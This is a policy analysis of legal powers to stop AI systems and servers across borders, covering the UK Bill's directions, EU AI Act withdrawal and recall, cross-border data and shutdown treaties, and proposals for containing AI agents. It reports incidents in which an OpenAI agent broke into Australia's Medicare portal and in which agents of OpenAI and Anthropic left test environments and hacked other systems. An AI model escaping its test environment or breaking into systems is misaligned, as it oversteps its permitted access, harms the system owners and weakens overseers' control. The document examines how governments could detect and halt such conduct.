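The Bill would also let ministers give directions on national security grounds, and in August the government proposed expanding these powers. These directions could stop some uses of an AI system.

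The British government has proposed a new power to deal with risky suppliers, adapted from the powers it used to restrict Huawei equipment in Britain's 5G networks (Martin, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, 2026). A minister could order an organisation that provides an essential service to stop using a supplier's products or services, or to remove or disable equipment it has already installed. The order could cover equipment outside Britain (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2026).

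Suppose an electricity company used an AI agent to help run its network, and ministers decided that the agent was a threat to national security. They could order the company to stop using it. But the order would not bind the developer, whose agent could keep working for other customers. The developer might not hear about the order, because ministers would not have to send it a copy and could require the electricity company to keep the order secret.

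Clause 43 of the Bill provides another type of direction, for national security risks from compromised computer systems. The government wanted to extend it to any organisation that carries out an activity essential to the economy or society, or supplies something such an activity depends on. An AI developer could therefore receive a direction if, for instance, hospitals relied on its model and the government had named the developer, or companies like it, in regulations.

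Whether a minister could use clause 43 to stop an AI system would depend on whose computers it had compromised. In the government's wording, the compromised system has to be one that the recipient uses for its essential work, or one associated with it. This leads to different results in two cases:

- **An agent takes over its developer's own servers.** If hospitals rely on those servers, the minister could perhaps order the developer to switch the agent off.
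- **An agent in a data centre breaks into a hospital's computers.** The minister could tell the hospital to protect itself, but it is much less clear that they could order the data centre to stop the agent.

New clause 12 would have covered the second case if the danger was catastrophic. The directions are therefore not a substitute for it, but they would let ministers act against smaller risks.

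Ministers would normally have to consult the organisation and the supplier before giving a supplier direction, but they could skip this if it was impractical or would harm national security. In urgent cases, they could immediately bring new kinds of organisation under either type of direction through regulations that would lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approved them. An organisation that disobeyed a direction could face a financial penalty.

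### The October clause on AI incidents

The UK government broadened its plans for AI in October. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* on 13 October that the government intended to change the law and introduce new arrangements for responding to incidents.

The UK government tabled an amendment to the Bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. The government would consult the industry and work out the details in secondary legislation.

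In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes the same clause as a major expansion of state power. Smith says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and sanction them if they refused. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could come under the Bill as a "critical supplier".

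Both descriptions could be accurate, because a clause meant for investigating incidents can still give ministers wide discretion, especially when they will settle the details later. But neither Smith nor Telecompaper describes a power to switch off a system. Inspectors who found that an agent was dangerous might still need another power, or the developer's agreement, to stop it.

Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine the clause and that more regulation could delay British access to foreign models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These figures suggest that regulation can delay or prevent access to models, but they don't show how much delay an inspection power would add.

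The Bill was still not law in early December. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). At this stage, the two Houses mainly settle their remaining disagreements, so Parliament is unlikely to add a shutdown power that the government opposes.

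### The EU's power over AI models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for safety measures if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, which is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

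The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. It has had this power since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

A case could go as follows:

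1. The Commission asks the provider for documents and other information.
2. If that isn't enough to judge whether the provider is following the rules, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. The Commission may discuss possible solutions with the provider and make the provider's promises binding.
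4. If necessary, it asks the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it. The provider can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The Act sets no overall deadline for this process. The process suits a model with a persistent safety problem better than an agent that is currently breaking into a computer.

### Withdrawing a model and stopping a copy

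The AI Act defines the withdrawal of an AI system as preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Withdrawal doesn't necessarily stop people from using systems they already have. A recall goes further and can involve taking a system out of service or disabling it after customers have received it. Both definitions refer to AI systems rather than the models inside them, so it is uncertain how far the recall of a model extends.

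The practical effect of these powers depends on where the model is running. A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run a copy.

| Where the model runs | What the provider can do | What may keep running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider's own servers | Cut off customers in the EU or stop the model completely | The service outside the EU |
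| A cloud company's servers, under licence | End the licence and tell the cloud company to remove the model | The model, until the cloud company acts |
| A server rented by someone who downloaded the weights | Remove the official download | The downloaded copy and any copies made from it |

In the fraud example, suppose the program on the server in state B writes its messages using a model whose weights were downloaded. The Commission could make the developer withdraw that model throughout the EU, but the program would keep running. It also could not use Article 93 to make the hosting company switch off the server, because the company is not the model's provider. The police would need another power, such as a freezing order if B was in the EU.

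The Commission would have more influence if the program depended on a model running on the developer's own servers. The developer could then close the fraudster's account under its terms of service and cut the program off from the model long before the Commission finished an evaluation.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

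The British shutdown proposals would not have applied to this breach, because the portal was not one of the systems the Bill protects. They probably would not have applied even if the agent had broken into a similar British health portal, since a breach with minor effects is far from a catastrophe. Ministers could have ordered the health service to stop using OpenAI's products, but that would not have stopped an agent from breaking in from outside.

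The Bill's reporting rules are more relevant. According to Business Quarter, an organisation would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The rules would cover some breaches that had not disrupted a service. But a health service that failed to notice the agent would have nothing to report. OpenAI would be more likely to know what its agent had done, but any duty to report it might depend on the regulations made under the October clause.

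If British officials did learn of a breach in Australia, the Bill should not prevent them from passing on the information. According to Telecompaper, the government plans to limit international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Australia.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary EU code that OpenAI has signed sets a limit of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. However, the Act defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as death or serious damage to property, so a breach with minor effects might not count. The Act also does not require OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

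The Act might not apply if OpenAI was only testing the agent. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers agents that escaped from test environments, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an agent on a live government website was operating in those conditions, and a developer could reply that it never meant to test the agent there.

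The Commission may soon have to take a position on this. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems.

### Missing information or missing power

Lack of information was the main obstacle in the Medicare case. The Australian government did not know about the breach for at least two months, so it could not ask OpenAI to stop the agent or explain what it had done. If it had known, it could have taken the portal offline or fixed the weakness the agent used, without any power over a foreign company. OpenAI could also have stopped the agent, and it had strong commercial reasons to agree to a government's request. A legal power to force a shutdown would have mattered only if OpenAI had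 refused.

A reporting deadline would have helped only if OpenAI knew about the breach in time. The British 24-hour limit and the EU's five-day limit both start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. If OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed old records, better monitoring would have helped more than a shorter deadline. Inspectors with the powers Smith describes could check whether a developer was monitoring its agents properly.

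Australia's agreement with the United States would not have solved the problem either. Police have to suspect a crime before they can ask for evidence of it. Even after they learned of the breach, the agreement's ban on targeting American companies might have blocked their request, because if OpenAI was running the agent for itself, the records would be about OpenAI's own conduct rather than a customer's. Police would probably have needed mutual legal assistance or OpenAI's voluntary help.

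If a criminal ran a downloaded model on a rented server in B, the main obstacle would instead be getting the server switched off. The portal's staff might notice the attack within minutes and trace it to the server's IP address. But if the hosting company ignored their complaints, they would have no quick way to make it switch the server off.

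## Why states agreed on data before shutdown

The instruments give very different answers to the four questions about who must act, what they must do, how fast, and what follows refusal.

| Instrument | Who must act | What they must do | How fast | What follows refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLOUD Act agreements | Company in the partner country | Produce or preserve data, or intercept messages | No deadline in the agreements | Penalties only under the issuing state's own law |
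| European Production Order | Company's addressee in the EU | Produce data | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Host state enforces the order, with fines of up to 2% of turnover |
| Budapest and UN conventions (UN treaty not in force) | Host state | Preserve, search or secure data; the UN treaty adds freezing equipment | No fixed deadline | Host state must give reasons |
| EU freezing order | Host state | Freeze property, possibly including a server | If urgent, 48 hours to decide and 48 to act | No set penalty for the host state |
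| EU removal order | Company that hosts public posts | Remove or block terrorist content | 1 hour | Host state can fine the company up to 4% of turnover |
| EU consumer protection request | Host state's consumer authority | Stop the business, if necessary by disabling its website | 6 months | Authority must give reasons |
| British suspension order | Domain or IP address company anywhere | Prevent access to the name or address | Any deadline in the order | Contempt of court, which is hard to punish abroad |
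| Australian data disruption warrant | Australian police | Alter or delete data | While the warrant lasts, up to 90 days | Without foreign consent, police may not touch a server they know is abroad |
| EU AI Act request | Provider of an AI model | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | No overall deadline | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The removal order is the only instrument that requires a company in another country to disable something and is backed by that country's penalties, but it covers only terrorist content. The European Production Order, which compels companies to hand over data, has the same backing for a far wider range of crimes. The treaties do not explain this difference. Several explanations are plausible, but some fit the cases much better than others.

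### The law blocked disclosure but not disconnection

American law barred companies from giving message content to foreign governments, so even a willing company needed Congress to change the law. A hosting company, however, can usually cut off a fraudulent customer under its own terms of service. Governments therefore had a more pressing reason to negotiate about data than about shutdown.

Police have shut down a lot of infrastructure without a shutdown treaty. Britain had no legal power to make companies suspend domain names or IP addresses before 2026, but the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* says that voluntary suspension worked well within the country. An international coalition also targeted criminals' copies of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing program that hackers use to break into networks. ITPro's *Hundreds of Cobalt Strike servers have been taken offline*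 reports that the coalition identified 690 IP addresses in 27 countries and took down 593 of them by the end of the week. Companies helped by sharing threat information with the police in real time.

Operation Endgame, an international campaign against malware, had similar results. In its 2025 round, authorities in Germany alone took 50 servers offline and removed 650 domains from criminals' control, according to heise online's *Operation Endgame 2.0*. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* describes how the agency helped make existing forms of judicial cooperation work for the operation. Nextgov's *European officials highlight private sector help in major cybercrime takedowns* (2026) reports that senior Dutch, British and German cybercrime officers credited private companies with helping in major takedowns.

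American authorities often compel companies at home and ask for help abroad. *The Prohibition on Extraterritorial Enforcement Jurisdiction in the Datasphere* (Lubin, 2022) describes how the FBI and Microsoft have dealt with botnets, networks of infected computers that one person controls remotely. They got court orders that forced American companies to lock domain names or disable IP addresses, then showed those orders to foreign internet providers and asked them to help voluntarily.

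This explanation fits the CLOUD Act agreements well but the EU's production orders less well. The EU mainly faced delay and refusal, rather than a ban like the American one, and responded by making orders for data binding. Hosting companies and registries can also refuse to shut something down, so if refusal justified binding orders for data, it could have justified them for shutdown too.

### Copying leaves the service running

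A company can copy one customer's data without affecting anyone else, but a shutdown may cut off people who have nothing to do with the case. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that hackers could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argues that this was probably the only way to comply, because the company could not in practice offer the models to Americans alone. The government later reversed the order.

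If the government had instead demanded records about suspicious users, everyone else could have kept using the models. States would understandably be more cautious about giving each other powers to disable systems.

But EU states already accept some risk to bystanders under the freezing rules, which normally make the issuing state cover any damages. States could have negotiated similar protections for shutdown orders. The danger to bystanders is a good reason to keep such orders narrow, but not to rule them out.

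### EncroChat

Disclosure can also do serious harm, and police sometimes have to choose between gathering evidence from a service and shutting it down. They faced that choice with EncroChat, which sold encrypted phones that were popular with organised criminals.

French police began investigating EncroChat in 2017 and found that it ran on servers in France, according to the *Joint Eurojust-Europol press release* (2020), so they did not need another country's help to reach the servers. They hacked the service instead of switching it off. Investigators put spyware on a server in Roubaix, which then installed it on customers' phones through a fake update, according to an Advocate General's opinion from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023). A court in Lille had authorised the operation.

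The spyware started collecting data on 1 April 2020. Police read many messages as users sent them, until EncroChat noticed on 13 June and told its customers to throw away their phones. During those ten weeks, drug dealers and gunmen kept using the service to organise crimes. Computer Weekly's *Inside the Met Police's investigation into EncroChat crime gangs* reports that police sometimes let criminals go free to keep the operation secret.

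By June 2023, the EncroChat operation had led to 6,558 arrests, and authorities had seized or frozen almost €900 million, according to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023). Britain's National Crime Agency said it had mitigated more than 200 threats to life.

Switching off EncroChat in April would have lost most of this evidence, and its customers could have bought other encrypted phones. Wilde and Landi interviewed current and former police officials for a Carnegie study of such operations. They found that takedowns can hold criminals back at least temporarily, but some groups rebuild quickly and cheaply. The arrests had limits too, as BBC figures three years later showed no measurable fall in illegal drug use in Britain.

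Waiting to shut down EncroChat made sense largely because police could learn from the messages whom to protect. Waiting makes less sense in the fake-bank fraud. Another week of surveillance might identify the fraudster, but the program could empty more accounts every day, and police might not be able to warn every victim in time. Police have fewer options in such cases if a treaty only provides for access to evidence.

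EncroChat also undermines the idea that disclosure is always milder than shutdown. A lawful user could have replaced a disconnected phone, but could not undo the disclosure of a private conversation to the police. The spyware collected data from more than 66,000 users worldwide whom French investigators did not individually suspect, according to *EncroChat*, a chronology of the court cases in the legal journal eucrim. *Mass hacking and fundamental rights* (2024), a guest article on the website of the digital rights network EDRi, asks whether the EU's highest court missed an opportunity in its ruling on the case.

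The harm from disclosure is harder to see, however. Customers notice immediately when a phone stops working, but EncroChat's users did not learn about the surveillance for ten weeks. This may be one reason governments agree more easily on access to data, even when the intrusion is severe.

### Prosecutors want trials

Justice ministries played a large part in negotiating the data agreements. They usually aim to bring cases to court, which could explain why they asked for evidence and gave less thought to stopping crimes in progress. In a 2022 speech to a security conference, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, Monaco told American investigators to consider disruption at every stage of a cybercrime case, even if it might tip off suspects and jeopardise charges. She acknowledged this was "not the first instinct for trial lawyers".

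EU law offers some support for this explanation. Authorities can issue a European Production Order only for a crime that has already happened. By contrast, the two EU laws that let authorities remove content or disable websites across borders are single-market laws, designed to stop harmful services from spreading between member states.

The habits of prosecutors probably shaped how negotiators defined the problem, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The CLOUD Act agreements fit this explanation less well. Their purposes include preventing crime, yet neither agreement includes a power to stop it. The US Justice Department has also carried out more disruption operations, such as the PlugX clean-up, but has not gained a treaty power to order shutdowns abroad.

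### Shutdown looks like foreign policing

Another explanation is that states see a shutdown order as an attempt by foreign police to enforce their own law on the host state's territory. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, an international court held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without a rule permitting it.

But many governments apply the same rule to evidence. In a 2013 United Nations survey that Lubin cites, two-thirds of the 47 responding countries said foreign police could not access computer systems or data without going through a formal process. Russia opposed the Budapest Convention partly because it lets investigators get data from another country without asking that country's government, if someone entitled to disclose the data agrees.

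Governments don't always follow the rule. The Netherlands said in 2019 that using investigative powers across borders traditionally violates sovereignty unless the other country has agreed. But earlier that decade, Dutch police had acted against a foreign botnet and a hidden server storing child abuse images without seeking cooperation from the countries where the servers were.

Sovereignty alone therefore does not explain why states agreed on data first, because they could have consented to shutdowns in advance, as they did to requests for data. Data requests and shutdowns also differ in what happens after an objection, and that difference explains more.

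The spyware used in the EncroChat interception affected users in 122 countries, including about 4,600 in Germany. In 2024, the EU's highest court found that France had to notify Germany of the interception and give it 96 hours to object, according to Computer Weekly's *European Court of Justice ruling on EncroChat*. In June 2025, France's highest criminal court accepted the duty to notify other EU states. Computer Weekly reports that courts could exclude evidence if France fails to give notice.

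A host state that objects to surveillance may still be able to keep the evidence out of a trial. But if it objects to a shutdown 96 hours afterward, the hospital or business that lost its computer system has already been harmed. Host states therefore have more reason to insist on approving shutdowns beforehand, which makes a fast procedure harder to negotiate.

### Nayara Energy

Governments also fear that a foreign power could switch off systems their economies depend on. In July 2025, the EU put Nayara Energy, a large Indian oil refiner, on its Russia sanctions list. The Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13% of Nayara. Within days, Microsoft suspended Nayara's access to email, Teams and other services.

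*When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) found no public evidence that the EU had ordered Microsoft to do this. Sanctions law forbids people and companies in the EU from providing "economic resources" to anyone on the list, and European Commission guidance says services can count. Microsoft has subsidiaries and staff in the EU, so it may have suspended everything to avoid breaking the law while it worked out what was allowed.

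Open Magazine's *Who Holds the Kill Switch?* points out that no Indian court had ordered Microsoft to suspend Nayara's services. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court and complained that it had received no notice. The Indian government said it did not recognise unilateral sanctions. Microsoft restored the services just before a hearing and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running.

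Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, sees a pattern that goes beyond American control of technology:

- In 2019, Adobe announced that it would cut off its software in Venezuela because of American sanctions. It got a licence and restored service within weeks.
- In 2022, a Dutch bank that was still solvent collapsed after American and British sanctions on its Russian parent company. Other banks blocked its accounts, and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer support it.

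From India's point of view, a foreign law had disabled an important company's systems without involving Indian authorities. A government with that experience might well refuse a treaty that gave foreign authorities a formal shutdown power, especially if its hospitals and banks relied on foreign cloud companies.

Countries signed the Budapest Convention in 2001, and Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, years before the Nayara dispute. The dispute is therefore much better evidence of why a shutdown treaty would be difficult now than of why earlier negotiators left shutdown powers out.

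The Nayara case also supports having rules. Microsoft could suspend the company's services without a treaty, so the lack of one did not protect India. An agreement could have required notice, reasons and a quick review before an important company lost its email.

The United States may have little interest in an agreement on shutdown. In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, Chavez (2026) distinguishes between the American government's power to obtain the data of foreign users of American technology, through laws such as the CLOUD Act, and its power to cut those users off, mainly through sanctions and export controls. Because so many countries rely on American companies, Washington can already disable services abroad by giving orders to those companies. A treaty would mostly restrict that power, whereas the data agreements let America's partners do something American law had prevented.

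### Disagreement about what should be unlawful

States also disagree about which speech and conduct should be crimes, and this seems to matter more for disabling measures than for sharing evidence. The UN cybercrime treaty requires states to help collect evidence of any serious crime, but to freeze and confiscate equipment only for a list of agreed crimes. Similarly, EU states had already agreed on a definition of terrorist content when they accepted one-hour removal orders for it.

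Most countries already treat fraud and malicious software as crimes, so states could have agreed on a shutdown treaty that covered those offences and left out political speech. The UN treaty's list of crimes shows that this kind of compromise is possible. Disagreement about speech therefore cannot explain why no such treaty exists.

Even a narrow list can lead to arguments about individual cases. Dutch police seized a server belonging to Autistici/Inventati, an Italian internet provider, at the request of American authorities. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request* says the case raises questions about terrorism sanctions and Europe's vulnerability to American legal measures. Here, cooperation between two governments affected a provider in a third country. A shutdown agreement between two governments could similarly affect people whose own government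 had no say in it.

AI agents add another difficulty. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers without anyone intending it, there may be no crime to support a freezing order or a British suspension order. Even if countries agreed that someone should stop the agent, they could lack a criminal case on which to base a request.

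### Finding the system first

Starting with data also makes practical sense because police often need it to find out what to shut down. In the fake-bank fraud, they might see only the page's domain name and the address that sends the messages. The hosting company's records could reveal other servers under the same customer's name. Shutting down one server before getting those records might warn the fraudster and leave the rest running.

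This explains why a data agreement might come first, but not why no shutdown agreement has followed in the 25 years since the Budapest Convention. In many frauds, the victim's bank can see the attacking server's address immediately, so police know which hosting company to contact before they know who the customer is.

### Blocking at home

A country may be able to protect its residents without getting a foreign server switched off, by having its own internet providers block access to it. In CircleID's *The Post-MLAT Era* (2026), Kenny Huang, who chairs Taiwan's network information centre, argues for "dynamic injunctions", in which a court approves an initial blocking order and the authorities can then add new addresses to it without starting another case.

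This would help with the fake bank's page. If the fraudster moved it to a new domain, A's authorities could block that name too, perhaps within hours. Huang says more than 90% of ordinary users give up when they find a malicious domain blocked, but cites no study for the figure.

Blocking would not stop the program from using passwords it had already stolen. The British government similarly rejected a power to shut down AI systems, arguing that a domestic ban would do little about a system running abroad. A blocklist that grows without a new court hearing could also include innocent sites, especially if officials rely on automated tools to choose which sites to block. Huang supports judicial review and appeals, but a wrongly blocked site would already have lost visitors by the time it appealed.

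Blocking therefore reduces the need for foreign help when a page harms only people who open it. It is less useful against a program that attacks computers directly, unless the victims can block its traffic and the program cannot switch to another address.

### Proposals for cross-border containment

Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, has made the proposal that comes closest to a cross-border containment procedure. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, an article for the American think tank CEPA, wants governments to decide in advance when a company may act against a dangerous AI agent on systems it controls. The company could then:

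- withdraw the agent's access to other systems
- isolate the computers it uses
- suspend the agent or put it in a safe mode.

The steps would have to be narrow and reversible. Public authorities would take over if the company needed to go further, and entering another country's systems would require government authorisation. Baldoni also wants NATO and the EU to help make American and European allies' procedures for immediate containment compatible.

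The main advantage is speed. If an AI agent ran the fake-bank fraud, the hosting company in B could pause the agent's virtual machine within minutes of a credible report from A, without waiting for a court in either country. Advance approval might also reassure a company that fears its customer will sue. Police could still get evidence from the paused machine.

But permission to act does not help against a company that refuses. Baldoni does not propose a penalty for refusal, a deadline, or a way for the customer to appeal, and does not specify whose threshold would apply if A considered the agent dangerous and B did not. Baldoni does recognise that governments need enough technical expertise to check what companies tell them.

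Chavez starts from the opposite problem of how to stop governments from cutting off systems too readily. Under his proposal, the United States could cut off an ally or trusted partner only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions or a serious security breach. It would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem. It would also have to try lesser measures before a full cut-off and keep AI running for essential public services. Genuine emergencies would have a faster procedure.

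These rules might have improved the June order against Anthropic. The company said the flaw was fixable, so notice could have given it time to fix it. Requiring the narrowest possible restriction would have helped less if Anthropic really had no practical way to separate American users from foreign ones.

Chavez would first put the rules into agreements under an American programme that promotes AI exports, then write them into law. Until Congress acted, a later administration could abandon them, although breaking a public promise to an ally would hurt the United States diplomatically.

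Christakis proposes a broader framework for democracies whose sanctions and similar measures affect digital services elsewhere. Governments would agree on how sanctions apply to these services, contact each other quickly when their laws conflict, and protect essential and humanitarian services. Like Chavez's rules, this framework could have helped Nayara, but it would not give A a way to stop a fraud in B. It might still make a shutdown agreement easier to accept by giving governments some protection against misuse of that agreement.

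Two other proposals deal with parts of the problem. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) calls for a real-time EU monitoring strategy, which could help authorities discover an attack sooner. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues that states already have a duty to try to prevent AI agents on their territory from harming people and companies in other countries. A could cite that duty when asking B to act, but the article acknowledges that international law has no central system to enforce it.

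None of these proposals would require a hosting company in B to act quickly at A's request. EU law already contains most of the rules such a system would need. A company could be required to pause a virtual machine within an hour, the current EU deadline for removing terrorist content, and keep a copy of its contents. B's authorities could review the order within 72 hours and restart the machine if they disagreed. If B had to compensate an innocent customer, A could reimburse B, as under the freezing rules.

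Pausing a hospital's machine for even an hour could endanger patients, so such systems would need an exception or prior approval. Governments would also have to agree on a short list of harms and trust each other's courts. They would probably limit the arrangement to close partners, and a careful fraudster could then rent a server in a country outside it.
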